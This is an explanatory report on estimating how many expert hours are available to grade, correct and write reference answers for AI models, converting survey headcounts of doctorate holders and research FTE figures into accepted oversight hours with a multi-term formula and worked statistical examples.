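# Converting specialist headcounts into available expert oversight hours

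## The steps from a count of people to a count of hours

Expert oversight is the work specialists do when they judge, grade or correct the output of AI models, or write reference answers for it, during training, evaluation or use. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, pay for much of this work by the hour, often through firms that recruit lawyers, scientists and other professionals on short contracts. Statistics offices, however, publish counts of people, such as how many residents hold a doctorate in chemistry or work as researchers. Determining whether a field has enough specialists to check AI output in that field therefore requires converting the count of people into a count of hours.

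The conversion shrinks the number a good deal. Some people with the right degree have retired or moved to other work. Others have employers who forbid outside jobs, and most of those who are free to take one may not want it. Those who sign up sell a few hours a week, and some of that time goes to training or to work that the buyer discards.

### What specialists do for AI developers

The simplest job is to answer a hard question well. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions, which took about two hours each on average. One task was to compare methods for testing variants in regulatory DNA and make a recommendation for a budget under $50,000. OpenAI used the answers to help its models handle similar questions from customers. Other jobs start from what a model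 has already written. Mercor's *PhD Student / Graduate*, a posting from one of the recruiting firms, lists duties that include revising model answers for accuracy and clarity, evaluating outputs of different lengths and styles, and writing "gold" responses for especially complex prompts.

Specialists also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person or another model can use to grade an answer. A computer can check whether code runs, but there is no such test for a financial analysis. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to spell out what good work looks like, according to an article from The Verge and New York Magazine excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. The rubric for a single legal task in *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a test of long professional writing, took more than 10 hours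 of expert effort. Language models can write a first draft, as they did for *Xpertbench* (2026) using reference answers from experts. Experts still wrote the detailed criteria for that test, at least one more expert in the same field reviewed each set, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks.

Checking long pieces of work takes even more time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, used assignments that take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Experts wrote each assignment and produced a finished piece of work to compare with the models' work, and each of the 1,320 tasks received about five human reviews. For a subset of 220 tasks, specialists ranked model and human work without knowing which was which, and a single comparison took over an hour. The published results use nine comparisons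 per task for each model, or 1,980 per model. If the graders made each comparison separately, evaluating one model took about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for one person.

A headcount is a poor guide to how much expert time a developer can obtain, partly because buyers require more than a degree. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years in the occupation, a strong record of recognition and promotion, a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Recruiting firms' figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Mercor says that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, while its competitor Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. Neither figure measures hours, and dividing one by the other would be meaningless because they come from different companies and Scale AI's figure counts people with degrees, whether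 or not they worked in a given week.

### Headcount, full-time equivalent and the full-time year

A headcount is the number of people in a group, however many hours each works. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to research statistics, counts everyone who makes an appreciable contribution to research and development (R&D), preferably on a fixed date.

Full-time equivalent (FTE) is the total effort spent on an activity divided by the effort of one full-time schedule. Two half-time employees therefore make one FTE, as in the worked table in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Workforce Statistics Sources* (2020). Research FTE counts only time spent on R&D, so a professor who spends 40% of the year on research and the rest on teaching adds 1 to the headcount and 0.4 to the research FTE.

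The professor's other 0.6 is teaching, and neither statistic indicates whether the professor has a free evening. FTE figures can also include hours when employees are not at work. In *Estimating Employment Levels and the Employment Summary (Schedule Q)* (2025), the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies to count annual and sick leave as hours worked when they report FTE. OMB tells them to exclude leave and training when they estimate how many people a workload requires.

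By convention, a full-time year is 2,000 working hours, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management* uses this figure for accident rates, treating 20 million hours as the work of 10,000 full-time employees. An example in the Social Security Administration's *Workpower Analysis* (1996) instead starts from 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week for 52 weeks, and subtracts 303.5 hours of holidays and leave to get 1,776.5 productive hours. The choice of convention changes the result by about a tenth, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in the calculation.

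### The formula

The conversion multiplies seven terms:

accepted hours per year = N × e × f × p × w × h × y

An accepted hour is a paid expert hour that yields work the buyer keeps after vetting, training and quality control. The table defines each symbol and shows one example worked through the steps. All the input values are invented and do not describe any actual field.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value | Running result |
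|---|---|---|---|
| N | people with the credential | 10,000 | 10,000 people |
| e | share of them who are working | 0.85 | 8,500 people |
| f | share of those still active in the needed field | 0.5 | 4,250 people |
| p | permitted share: employer, visa and contracts allow side work | 0.8 | 3,400 people |
| w | participation rate: share of permitted specialists who take the work at a given rate of pay | 0.1 | 340 people |
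| h | paid hours a year per participant | 200 | 68,000 hours |
| y | share of paid hours that become accepted hours | 0.7 | 47,600 hours |

Side work means paid work in addition to a main job. The 340 participants in the example supply 47,600 accepted hours, or about 24 years of full-time work. Counting each of the 10,000 credential holders as a full-time worker would give 20 million hours, about 420 times as many.

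Each share applies only to the people left after the previous step. The participation rate is a fraction of the specialists who may take side work. A survey that asked all active specialists whether they do such work would give the product of p and w, so applying a separate permitted share to its result would remove the same people twice. Similarly, if N comes from a register of people now practising in the field, e and f are both 1. National research statistics need particular care because a research FTE figure already excludes the time people spend on other duties.

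Two of the terms, w and h, depend on pay. More specialists would presumably take part at $300 an hour than at $50, and some would work longer, so a result holds only for a stated pay rate.

Because the terms multiply, modest errors compound. Setting e, f, p, w and y each 20% too high gives about two and a half times the correct answer. One poorly known term can make the result just as wrong. If the participation rate in the example could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2, the result could range from 23,800 to 95,200 hours, even if the other six values are accurate.

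The formula also drops everyone without a job at the second step, though the article in The Verge and New York Magazine describes highly educated people who are unemployed or underemployed as a rich source of recruits for the data companies. A person between jobs might sell 30 hours a week, compared with four for an employed specialist. If there are many such people, they need a separate line with their own participation rate and hours. Specialists whom AI developers employ full time also need one.

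### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"The field has X hours of expertise" can mean at least four different things, which in the invented example range from 47,600 to 8.5 million hours.

The largest count is all hours worked, which measures how much labour the field performs now. A draft international resolution on working time, available from the UN Statistics Division, defines hours actually worked as time spent, across all of a person's jobs, on activities that contribute to the production of goods and services. If the 4,250 active specialists in the example each work a full-time year (a further assumption), they work 8.5 million hours. This total is a reasonable measure of the field's size, but AI developers cannot buy most of those hours because nearly all of them are already spent in laboratories and lecture rooms or with patients and clients.

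Hours that could be freed are the part of this time that specialists could move to oversight if their institutions rearranged their duties. A university might cut committee work, or a government might pay hospitals to release clinicians for a day a month. This figure matters much more to a ministry planning for an emergency than to a company hiring next week. If employers in the example released a tenth of working time, again an invented figure, they would free 850,000 hours, though organisations might not use those hours for oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about oversight of AI research itself, distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight that organisations achieve, and notes that they may forgo oversight because of cost or negligence.

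Hours offered at a price are the hours specialists will sell at a given rate. In the example there are 68,000, on the simplifying assumption that buyers take every hour on offer. Many of these hours were never part of the 8.5 million, because specialists can do side work in the evenings and on weekends, so estimating them as a share of the working week would be a mistake. A related concept in labour statistics is time-related underemployment. *Time-related underemployment*, from Brunei's Department of Economic Planning and Statistics, defines it as having a job with too few hours while being willing and available to work more. Houston and Lindsay (2025), in *Reconceptualising labour utilisation and underutilisation with new 'full-time equivalent' employment and unemployment rates*, argue that such underemployment makes ordinary employment rates increasingly inadequate, and they propose full-time-equivalent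 rates instead. But the official definition covers only people who work less than a set number of hours, so it excludes a surgeon who already works 55 hours a week and would sell three more for enough money.

The price may also have to cover more than time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that whoever hires an expert pays that person to answer for the outcome, even when the review is short, and that its model of expert checking has to include this responsibility. In the model, companies go ahead without expert oversight when they can't afford it. Specialists may then offer hours that nobody buys, which is one way the simplifying assumption above could fail.

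Developers ultimately care about accepted hours, 47,600 in the example, which are the hours of expert time that end up in work they can use. The loss between paid and accepted hours is difficult to observe from outside, because published accounts usually count tasks instead of hours. *OfficeTown* (2026), a test of AI models on office work, engaged 71 experts. Its construction records cover 1,051 candidate tasks, and the final version contains 406. The share of tasks kept, 39%, would be the wrong value for y, because the rejected tasks may have taken less time than the others, and 12 of the 406 have no expert's annotation attached.

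Rejection does not always mean that the expert did poor work. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) kept a task only if three frontier models averaged below 60% on its rubric. An excellent case could be dropped because the models scored too high on it. Under such a rule, y should fall as models improve, even if the specialists are as good as before.

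Quality control also takes expert time. In the same clinical comparison, a second clinician reviewed every rubric, and any criterion on which at least two of three automated graders disagreed with the expert went back to the clinician for another decision. Those hours can be counted either as part of what a developer needs or as a loss that lowers y, but counting them in both places would overstate the shortage.

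How much a specialist catches in an accepted hour depends partly on the tools available. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2022) describes an early experiment on supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on two question-answering tests than either they or the assistant did alone. The same 47,600 hours could therefore cover more model output in one year than in another.

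## Choosing the headcount and removing people who are no longer working in the field

Official statistics cover the first three terms of the formula (the headcount N, the share e who are working, and the share f who are still active in the field) better than the other four. But statistics offices publish several counts for the same field, and one can be twice as large as another.

### Three starting counts

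An analyst can start with everyone who holds a doctorate in the field, everyone employed in the matching occupation, or everyone whose job is mainly research. In the United States, the Survey of Doctorate Recipients supplies all three counts. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, last ran it in 2023.

For example, NCSES's *U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate* reports 82,200 US residents with a doctorate in chemistry, excluding biochemistry. Of these, 10,950 are retired, and others have left chemistry for unrelated work. The count also leaves out people who work as chemists but have a doctorate in another subject.

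The occupation count is less than half as large. According to NCSES's *U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers, by occupation and employment status*, 38,100 doctorate holders work as chemists or as college teachers of chemistry. At least 4,950 of them, about one in eight, must have trained in another field, because only 33,150 people with chemistry doctorates work in any physical-science occupation, according to NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers working in science occupations*. The occupation count also leaves out chemists who now have a different job title, such as laboratory manager or medical scientist. The count needs to come from the column for employed people. The "total" for the two chemistry occupations, 44,800, includes retired chemists, because NCSES classes people without a job by their last occupation.

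Counting only researchers gives an even smaller number. NCSES asked employed people which two activities took the most hours in a typical week. In NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*, research and development comes first for 28,900 people with chemistry doctorates, though their research may not be in chemistry. This count excludes 11,800 who mainly teach and 16,500 who mainly work in management, sales or administration, many of whom could grade a chemistry answer. The count also depends heavily on whether research must be the main activity. Across all fields, research ranks first for 355,450 employed doctorate holders, but NCSES's companion table on primary or secondary activity lists 546,250 for whom it ranks first or second.

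In computing, counting by occupation gives a larger number than counting by degree. About 40,300 US residents hold a doctorate in computer and information sciences, while 76,900 doctorate holders work as computer and information scientists. Only 27,850 of those workers have a computing doctorate, and another 24,600 have one in engineering. An analyst who counted only computing doctorates would miss most of the doctorate holders working in the field.

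General labour surveys have the opposite problem, because most people in an occupation have no doctorate. NCSES's *Employed college graduates, by level of highest degree* reports 4.57 million graduates in computer and mathematical science occupations, of whom 207,000 have a doctorate as their highest degree. A developer that requires a doctorate has to count only the people in the occupation who have one.

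The research count is probably closest to what a developer wants for problems at the edge of current research, but the occupation count is better for grading standard material because it includes teachers. An analyst who wants to include retired or unemployed people can start from the degree count or the occupation count, which NCSES publishes with columns for those groups. The research count covers only employed people. An occupation count limited to employed people needs no further cut for e or f, but a count of chemistry doctorates now doing research still needs f to remove those whose research is in another field.

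### What the Survey of Doctorate Recipients covers

The 2023 figures in NCSES's *Survey of Doctorate Recipients* (2025) come from a sample of 125,262 people, about one in ten of those the survey represents. NCSES drew the sample from a register of everyone who has earned a research doctorate in the United States. Most had been in the previous round, and 10,000 were recent graduates. Respondents described their situation in the week of 1 February 2023. The survey was completed by 80,143 people, 71,161 of them living in the United States, and the response rate was 65%. NCSES then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the known population by field, degree year, sex and several other characteristics. Weighting cannot correct for differences that NCSES does not observe, for instance if very busy people are less likely to reply.

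Each estimate has a standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to another. NCSES calculates it by repeating the estimate with 104 alternative sets of weights, which stand in for different subsamples, and measuring the spread of the results. A range of two standard errors on either side of the estimate should contain the true figure about 95% of the time if sampling is the only source of error. For employed chemistry doctorates, the estimate is 69,150 and the standard error is 850, so the range is 67,450 to 70,850. Estimates for small groups are much less certain relative to their size. For unemployed chemistry doctorates, the estimate is 800 and the range is 450 to 1,150.

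The survey's exclusions matter more than its sampling error. It covers people with research doctorates in science, engineering and health, including psychology and the social sciences. Degrees intended mainly for practising a profession do not count, so physicians and lawyers without a research doctorate are excluded. The survey also excludes historians, people aged 76 or over, people who graduated after June 2021, and people whose only doctorates are from foreign universities. NCSES reports separately on another 163,450 people with US doctorates who live abroad.

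The figures for college graduates suggest how large the omissions are. They include 95,000 employed people whose highest degree is a doctorate in chemistry, 37% more than the Survey of Doctorate Recipients. For computer and information sciences, they include 83,000, compared with 36,350 in the Survey of Doctorate Recipients. Foreign degrees probably account for much of the gap, but the published table does not list them separately, and the two surveys may also differ in which degrees they class as doctorates. An analyst who scales N up to include the missing people should label the adjustment as an assumption.

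The figures are also nearly four years old. *NSF Seeks Input on Consolidated Science and Engineering Workforce Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that NCSES proposes to merge the survey with two others and begin collecting data in May 2027. New results are therefore unlikely before 2028.

### The share who are working

Of the 1,058,950 US residents in the survey's population, 803,700 worked full time and 104,950 part time. Another 122,450 were retired, 11,250 were unemployed, and 16,600 were neither working nor looking for work, for reasons such as family duties or illness. Dividing the 908,700 who were working by the total gives an e of 0.86.

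That average fits some fields badly. About 26% of people with a zoology doctorate are retired, compared with under 3% in neuroscience, which makes e 0.72 for zoology and 0.94 for neuroscience. Sampling error cannot explain a difference this large, since the standard error is 200 on an estimated 2,350 retired zoologists and 125 on an estimated 550 retired neuroscientists. Age probably explains much of it. In NCSES's *Retirement status by employment status among doctoral scientists and engineers*, the share who are retired and not working rises from 0.2% of people under 55 to 58.8% of those aged 71 to 75, and a field that has grown quickly has few members that old.

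About 32% of employed people with a doctorate in clinical psychology work part time, compared with 5% in neuroscience. NCSES defines full time as 35 hours or more a week in the principal job and disregards any other job, so these figures do not show that clinical psychologists have more time for additional paid work. A psychologist who spends 20 hours a week at a hospital and 20 in private practice counts as part time despite having a full week. A professor who counts as full time may already spend every Saturday consulting. NCSES dropped its questions on second jobs in 2010, so the current tables do not show how common either case is.

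### The share still active in the field

The simplest estimate of f is the number of a field's doctorate holders who work in that field's own occupation, divided by the number who are employed in any occupation. In chemistry, 33,150 of the 69,150 employed doctorate holders work as physical scientists, which gives an estimate of 0.48. The table applies this method to six fields, using NCSES figures. Each occupation includes college teachers of the subject.

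| Field of doctorate | Doctorate holders (N) | Share working (e) | Occupation counted as active | Share of workers in it (f) | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information sciences | 40,300 | 0.90 | computer and information scientists | 0.77 | 27,850 |
| Zoology | 8,950 | 0.72 | life scientists | 0.73 | 4,650 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 44,650 | 0.86 | mathematical scientists | 0.66 | 25,350 |
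| Economics | 32,600 | 0.86 | social scientists | 0.66 | 18,350 |
| Chemistry | 82,200 | 0.84 | physical scientists | 0.48 | 33,150 |
| Psychology | 135,750 | 0.83 | psychologists | 0.31 | 34,500 |

The f of 0.31 for psychology is misleading because it leaves out people in health occupations, which is presumably where NCSES puts most practising clinicians. Its table of broad occupations shows another 41,050 psychology doctorates there, and including them raises f to 0.67. An analyst should therefore check which occupations people trained in a field work in before counting those outside the obvious one as having left the field.

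Chemistry has a milder version of the same problem. About 9,300 people with chemistry doctorates work as life scientists, 4,950 as engineers and 3,100 as managers in science and engineering, and many of them presumably use chemistry every day. Only 12,800 work in occupations that NCSES considers unrelated to science and engineering. If everyone else counts as active, f is 0.81 and 56,350 people remain. This is too generous for most purposes because it includes anyone with a chemistry doctorate who now writes software. The estimate of 0.48 may be too strict, but it isn't a true minimum because some of the physical scientists it counts could be working in another physical science. The same method gives a similar 0.44 when applied to the survey of college graduates, which includes people missing from the doctorate survey.

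Asking people whether their job uses their degree would be more informative than using an occupation code. *Retirement Experiences of U.S.-Trained Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (Chang, Selfa and colleagues, 2025) gives the nearest published figure. Among US residents who had ever retired, 60.2% said the job they retired from was closely related to their doctorate. This figure covers all fields and mostly older people, so it is weak evidence about mid-career chemists. Still, it makes about 0.6 a reasonable assumption for chemistry, with 0.48 to 0.81 as the range to test.

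The official rate of involuntary out-of-field work is too narrow a measure to use for calculating f. It counts only people who work outside their doctoral field at least partly because they could not find a job in it, so it excludes someone who left chemistry for a better-paid job in finance. NCSES's *Involuntarily out-of-field rate among U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers* reports a rate of 2.7% overall and 3.7% in chemistry. Using the chemistry rate would give an f of 0.96, even though 19% of employed people with chemistry doctorates work in occupations unrelated to science and engineering.

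The rate can also be calculated by the field people enter. It is only 0.7% among people with computing doctorates, but NCSES's table by occupation gives 7.1% for doctorate holders who work as computer and information scientists. Some of these people wanted jobs in the subject they trained in, so a developer looking for experts in that subject might find good candidates among them whom a count based on current occupation would miss.

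### Retired, part-time and unemployed specialists

Multiplying by e makes sense for measuring the current workforce. For oversight hours, it means assuming that retired and unemployed people would supply none, so each group needs its own line, even if the values are rough.

Many doctorate holders go back to work after retiring. Chang and colleagues estimate that 194,500 US residents in the survey's population had retired at some point. Of these, 85,200 had since worked for pay, and 69,850 held a job in February 2023. Among people aged 71 to 75, 39.9% of doctorate holders were working, compared with 23.3% of all college graduates. More than half of those working doctorate holders had previously retired. NCSES's percentages imply that about 42% of psychology doctorate holders who had ever retired were working in 2023, compared with 32% in the physical and earth sciences.

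The jobs that returning retirees take resemble oversight work in some ways. Chang and colleagues found that 63.1% of returning retirees aged 55 to 75 worked part time, 40.0% worked remotely at least three days a week and 26.4% were self-employed. Only 5.2% of people who had not retired were self-employed. For 59.1% of the returning group, the job was closely related to their doctorate. Of those who had worked after retiring, 65.7% gave professional identity as a reason, 57.5% wanted extra income and 38.8% said that someone had asked them to continue or return. Approaching retired specialists directly might therefore recruit more of them than raising the hourly rate, though the survey did not test this.

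All 69,850 returning retirees are already among the 908,700 employed people, so adding the whole group of 194,500 to the workforce would count those returning retirees twice. Most of them (42,600) work part time, making up about two-fifths of all part-time workers in the survey. Part-time specialists should stay in the main calculation because they are also already counted as employed. If there is evidence about how many hours they would sell, the calculation can use a separate value of h for them.

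The people to add are those who are retired and not working. In the same survey, 95.0% of this group, or 118,350 people, reported being able to work at least part time if needed. But many may not want to. Of retirees who had not returned to work, 72.3% were very satisfied with retirement, and among everyone who had ever retired, 62.9% said that wanting more time for leisure and personal pursuits had encouraged them to retire. Retirees' knowledge also becomes outdated. Most retired specialists could meet GDPval's requirement of four years' experience, but a developer might also want someone who has used current laboratory methods.

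The share of retired people who keep up with their field is a better guide. Chang and colleagues found that 35.8% of fully retired doctorate holders had done professional activities related to their doctorate in the past year, and that 53.0% of those had spent at least 50 hours on them. So about 19% of fully retired doctorate holders had spent at least 50 hours on such activities. Assuming the same share holds for chemistry, about 2,100 of its 10,950 retired doctorate holders are still active by this measure.

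Whether active retirees matter to the estimate depends on how many hours they would sell. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the 33,150 chemistry doctorates working as physical scientists may take side work, that 10% of those do so, and that each sells 200 hours a year. They would supply about 530,000 paid hours. If all 2,100 active retirees are free to work, 10% take part, and each sells 500 hours, they would add 105,000 hours, about a sixth of the combined total. If 20% took part, their share would be over a quarter. Under these assumptions, dropping the retirees would remove a larger share of the hours than of the headcount. The loss would matter more in a field like zoology, where retired people are a larger part of the whole.

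Unemployed specialists are a much smaller group, about 1% of the survey's population, but each may have most of the week free. If an unemployed person would sell 1,000 hours a year and an employed one 200, and both groups were equally likely to take part, the 11,250 unemployed people would supply as many hours as 56,250 employed ones, or 6% of the employed total. Unemployed people may well be more likely to take part. If they were three times as likely, which is another invented value, they would supply 19% of the employed total. These hours are less dependable, because most people looking for a job hope to stop this work once they find one, and a count from a single week in 2023 does not show how long they would stay.

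## Using headcount and full-time-equivalent figures without discounting twice

The Survey of Doctorate Recipients counts people, but official research statistics often measure effort in full-time equivalents (FTE). The OECD treats FTE as the main measure for comparing research staff between countries, so an analyst who looks beyond the United States may find an FTE figure first. For the same group of researchers, FTE can be less than half the headcount. Using it as N in the formula may therefore undercount the hours by more than half.

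### The OECD's rules for the two measures

The OECD calculates research FTE by dividing the hours people actually spend on R&D in a period, usually a calendar year, by the hours conventionally worked in that period. The professor described earlier, who spends 40% of the year on research, therefore counts as 1 head and 0.4 research FTE. If the professor works only half the year, the FTE falls to 0.2, but the headcount is still 1 as long as the professor is in post on the day of the count.

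Each person counts as at most 1 FTE in a year. Someone who does research for 60 hours a week counts the same as someone who does it for 40, so the figure doesn't reflect overtime.

Headcounts can be too high. An academic who also does research as a consultant to a company may appear in both organisations' returns, and the OECD notes that the total is then closer to a number of jobs than a number of people. Very small contributions can also inflate the count, so in its manual the OECD advises statistics offices to check whether people who spend less than 10% of the year on R&D, about 20 working days, contribute enough to include. If the offices leave someone out of the FTE figure, they should leave that person out of the headcount too.

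### The figures for US universities

US universities had 394,534 researchers in fiscal 2024, equal to 209,336 research FTE, according to NCSES's *Headcount and FTEs of R&D personnel at higher education institutions*. The ratio of FTE to headcount is 0.53 and has stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 since fiscal 2020, when NCSES added the FTE question to its annual survey of university research.

The survey classifies people by the work they do, regardless of degree. Researchers conceive or create new knowledge, products or methods, or manage the projects that do so. Someone who runs an experiment that a researcher designed is usually an R&D technician. Universities must include everyone they pay any amount from research accounts, including through stipends or tuition waivers, so the figures include many students. Oklahoma State University's completed copy of NSF's *Higher Education Research and Development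 Survey FY 2024* lists 1,582 researchers, of whom 878 had a doctorate. The value 394,534 is therefore too high for N if a developer requires a doctorate.

The survey also leaves some people who do research out of both the headcount and the FTE, such as a historian who writes a book on an ordinary teaching salary with no research account. Because the survey does not collect personnel counts by field, applying the ratio of 0.53 to chemists or economists means assuming that it holds for them.

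### How much of the FTE figure is an estimate

When a university leaves a question blank, NCSES imputes the answer, meaning it fills in an estimate. NCSES's *Imputed amounts for FTEs, by personnel function* shows that 54,076 of the 209,336 research FTE, or 25.8%, were imputed. The researcher headcount is firmer, with an imputed share of 8.7% in *Imputed amounts for headcount of R&D personnel*.

The FTE question is hard to answer. NCSES (2025) reports a nonresponse rate of 22.9% for it, compared with 10.2% for the headcount question and under 5% for almost all the others. University of Kentucky researchers surveyed 159 research administrators about the form in 2023. SRAI's *Enhancing Data Collection and Utilization of HERD* (2025) reports that those who prepare the answers named FTE and the breakdown of headcount by demographic group among the three hardest questions. For fiscal 2024, NCSES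 imputed the University of Kentucky's headcount and FTE.

NCSES imputes a university's figure from its data for the previous year and the answers of similar institutions. This method can give several universities the same ratio of research FTE to headcount. In the fiscal 2024 table for individual universities, the ratio is 0.735 for MIT, Stanford and Caltech, and 0.446 for Georgia Tech, Iowa and Kentucky. All six FTE figures are imputed, so comparing MIT with Georgia Tech would not show anything about how their researchers divide their time. MIT, Stanford and Caltech alone account for about a fifth of all imputed research FTE.

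Auburn University in Alabama shows how far an imputed figure can be from the one a university later reports. For fiscal 2023, NCSES imputed 1,498 researchers and 682.5 FTE, a ratio of 0.456. The next year Auburn reported its own figures of 1,303 researchers and 350.6 FTE, a ratio of 0.269. FTE fell by almost half between the two tables, but most of that drop probably comes from replacing an estimate with a reported figure, not from a cut in research effort. Applying the imputed ratio to Auburn's 2024 headcount would give 594 FTE, 69% more than the university reported.

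The error can also go the other way. At the University of Miami, the imputed ratio for 2023 was 0.70 and the reported ratio for 2024 was 0.97. Reported figures can be just as erratic. Nova Southeastern University answered in both years, and its ratio fell from 0.96 to 0.13. Among large universities that answered in 2024, Arizona State reported 0.14 and Boston University 0.93. Researchers' working lives are unlikely to differ that much, and SRAI found that some administrators worry that universities interpret the survey's definitions differently.

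The national ratio is more reliable than these examples suggest because errors at different universities partly cancel. Even on the pessimistic assumption that every imputed FTE figure is too high by the same proportion as Auburn's ratio was, the national ratio would fall only from 0.53 to 0.47. A ratio for a single university, however, needs checking over several years. NCSES recalculates earlier imputations when new answers arrive, so analysts should take past years from the latest release.

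### Ratios in other sectors

The ratio of FTEs to headcount depends heavily on where researchers work. In Hungary in 2022, it was 0.41 for all research personnel in higher education and 0.84 for those in business, based on figures from the Hungarian Central Statistical Office (KSH). The table covers only researchers, not technicians or support staff. It includes figures from NCSES's *Headcount and FTEs of R&D personnel* for the US federally funded research centres, which outside organisations run for the government.

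| Researchers in | Headcount | Research FTE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US universities, fiscal 2024 | 394,534 | 209,336 | 0.53 |
| US federally funded research centres, fiscal 2025 | 45,978 | 37,690 | 0.82 |
| Hungarian higher education, 2022 | 29,899 | 11,804 | 0.39 |
| Hungarian government research units, 2022 | 7,960 | 6,302 | 0.79 |
| Hungarian business, 2022 | 32,237 | 27,659 | 0.86 |

Universities have the lowest ratios in both countries, as one would expect where researchers also teach. The table does not show that American academics spend a third more of their time on research than Hungarian academics, because the US survey includes only people with money from research accounts. A wider definition would add academics who do a little research alongside a full teaching load, and so lower the US ratio.

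### Why the missing 0.47 is not free time

Subtracting 209,336 from 394,534 leaves 185,198 person-years, or 370 million hours at 2,000 hours a year. Professors spend most of these hours on teaching, patient care and administration, which the university already pays for, so treating them as hours that researchers could sell would be a mistake.

Some of the gap between headcount and FTE is time when people are not employed in the job being counted. In one worked example in NSF's form, ten students each do research full time for ten weeks in the summer. They add 10 to the headcount and 2.0 to the FTE, based on a 49-week working year. The other 8.0 FTE is the rest of the year, when the students may be in class or working elsewhere.

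Part of the gap between headcount and FTE may be research time. Universities can calculate FTE from salaries, so a researcher who earns $150,000, of which $120,000 comes from research accounts, counts as 0.8 FTE. This method leaves out any research that person does during time paid for by the teaching budget.

The ratio of full-time equivalents to headcount describes how much of a job is research. Measuring how full the week is requires surveys of how people spend their time. Treating the gap between headcount and full-time equivalents as spare time would therefore be misleading. In the Hungarian figures, it would imply that researchers in higher education have more than four times as much spare time as researchers in business (0.61 of a year compared with 0.14).

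### How a research FTE discounts the same person twice

The opposite mistake is to underestimate the supply. This happens when an analyst uses research FTE as N and then multiplies it by a participation rate and by the hours of side work each participant sells.

Some professors count as 0.4 FTE because they teach for most of the week. If a tenth of them take side work and each of those sells 200 hours a year, the expected supply is 20 hours per professor. Multiplying this by 0.4 gives 8 hours, but that discounts for teaching twice, because the 200 hours already allow for it. A professor with no lectures to prepare might sell 400 hours.

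If we keep the same assumptions and also assume a permitted share of 0.8, the headcount of all US university researchers gives 6.3 million paid hours a year, while their research FTE gives 3.3 million. The difference does not reflect the researchers' willingness or ability to do the work.

This mistake also distorts comparisons between sectors, because it removes 61% of the hours from Hungarian higher education but only 14% from Hungarian business. Business has 8% more researchers than higher education, so it would supply 8% more hours if researchers in both sectors were equally likely to take side work and each sold the same number of hours. A calculation based on FTE would put business's supply at 2.3 times that of higher education, and a recruiter relying on it might wrongly neglect universities.

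### When to use each figure

Headcount is the right base when specialists sell hours on top of their jobs, because each person decides separately whether to take the work. The participation rate and hours per participant also both apply to people.

Headcount is also the better guide when a developer needs a variety of expertise. Ten researchers who each spend a tenth of the year on research add up to 1 FTE, the same as one full-time researcher, but they may know ten different subfields, while the full-time researcher probably knows one or two. Headcount is also more useful when a task needs independent opinions, because experts can't give a second opinion on their own work, however much time they have. In the clinical comparison, for example, a second clinician reviewed every rubric.

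Research FTE is the right figure when an employer reassigns research time. If a government paid US universities to move 5% of their research effort (an invented figure) to expert oversight, multiplying 209,336 FTE by 2,000 hours and by 0.05 would give 20.9 million paid hours a year. The calculation doesn't need the permitted share, the participation rate or the hours of side work, because the employer decides how much time to move. The paid hours still have to be multiplied by the share that become accepted hours. Using headcount would give 39.5 million paid hours, because it would treat everyone counted as a full-time researcher.

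Research FTE leaves out teaching and committee work, so it is too narrow if the employer would also release people from those duties. The calculation then needs the staff's total working time. An analyst can add reassigned hours to side work without double counting, as long as the side work takes place outside the main job.

### Recovering headcount where a country publishes only FTE

Dividing an FTE figure by the ratio of FTE to headcount gives an estimate of the headcount. The best ratio comes from the same country and sector in a nearby year. The method can be tested on Hungary, where KSH gives both figures for 2018 to 2022. For researchers in higher education, the ratio was 0.40 in 2021. Dividing the 2022 FTE of 11,804 by the unrounded 2021 ratio gives about 29,500 people, 1.4% below the actual headcount of 29,899. For business, the same method gives about 33,200, which is 2.8% too high.

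A ratio from the wrong group produces a much larger error. The 2021 ratio for all Hungarian sectors combined, 0.66, would give about 17,800 researchers in higher education, which is 41% too few. The US university ratio would give about 22,200, or 26% too few. An analyst who has only a national FTE total should therefore look for a breakdown by sector before dividing, and should label any ratio taken from another country as an assumption.

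If no headcount exists for any recent year, the statistics office's own method may provide the ratio of FTE to headcount. Many countries estimate university research FTE by multiplying staff numbers by an R&D coefficient, the share of working time that a category of staff spends on R&D. Dividing the FTE figure by that coefficient gives the original staff number. The OECD encourages countries to report their coefficients, and it recommends time-use surveys when other surveys or administrative records cannot supply them.

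The analyst has to convert research FTE to headcount separately for each category. In an invented example, professors with a coefficient of 0.4 and doctoral students with a coefficient of 0.8 each contribute 400 research FTE. There are then 1,000 professors and 500 students, or 1,500 people in all, but dividing the combined 800 FTE by the average coefficient of 0.6 would give only 1,333. If the office applied its coefficients to full-time posts instead of people, the result is a number of posts, and the analyst must also adjust for part-time staff. The coefficients may also be out of date, since the OECD proposes that countries repeat their time-use surveys only every five years or less.

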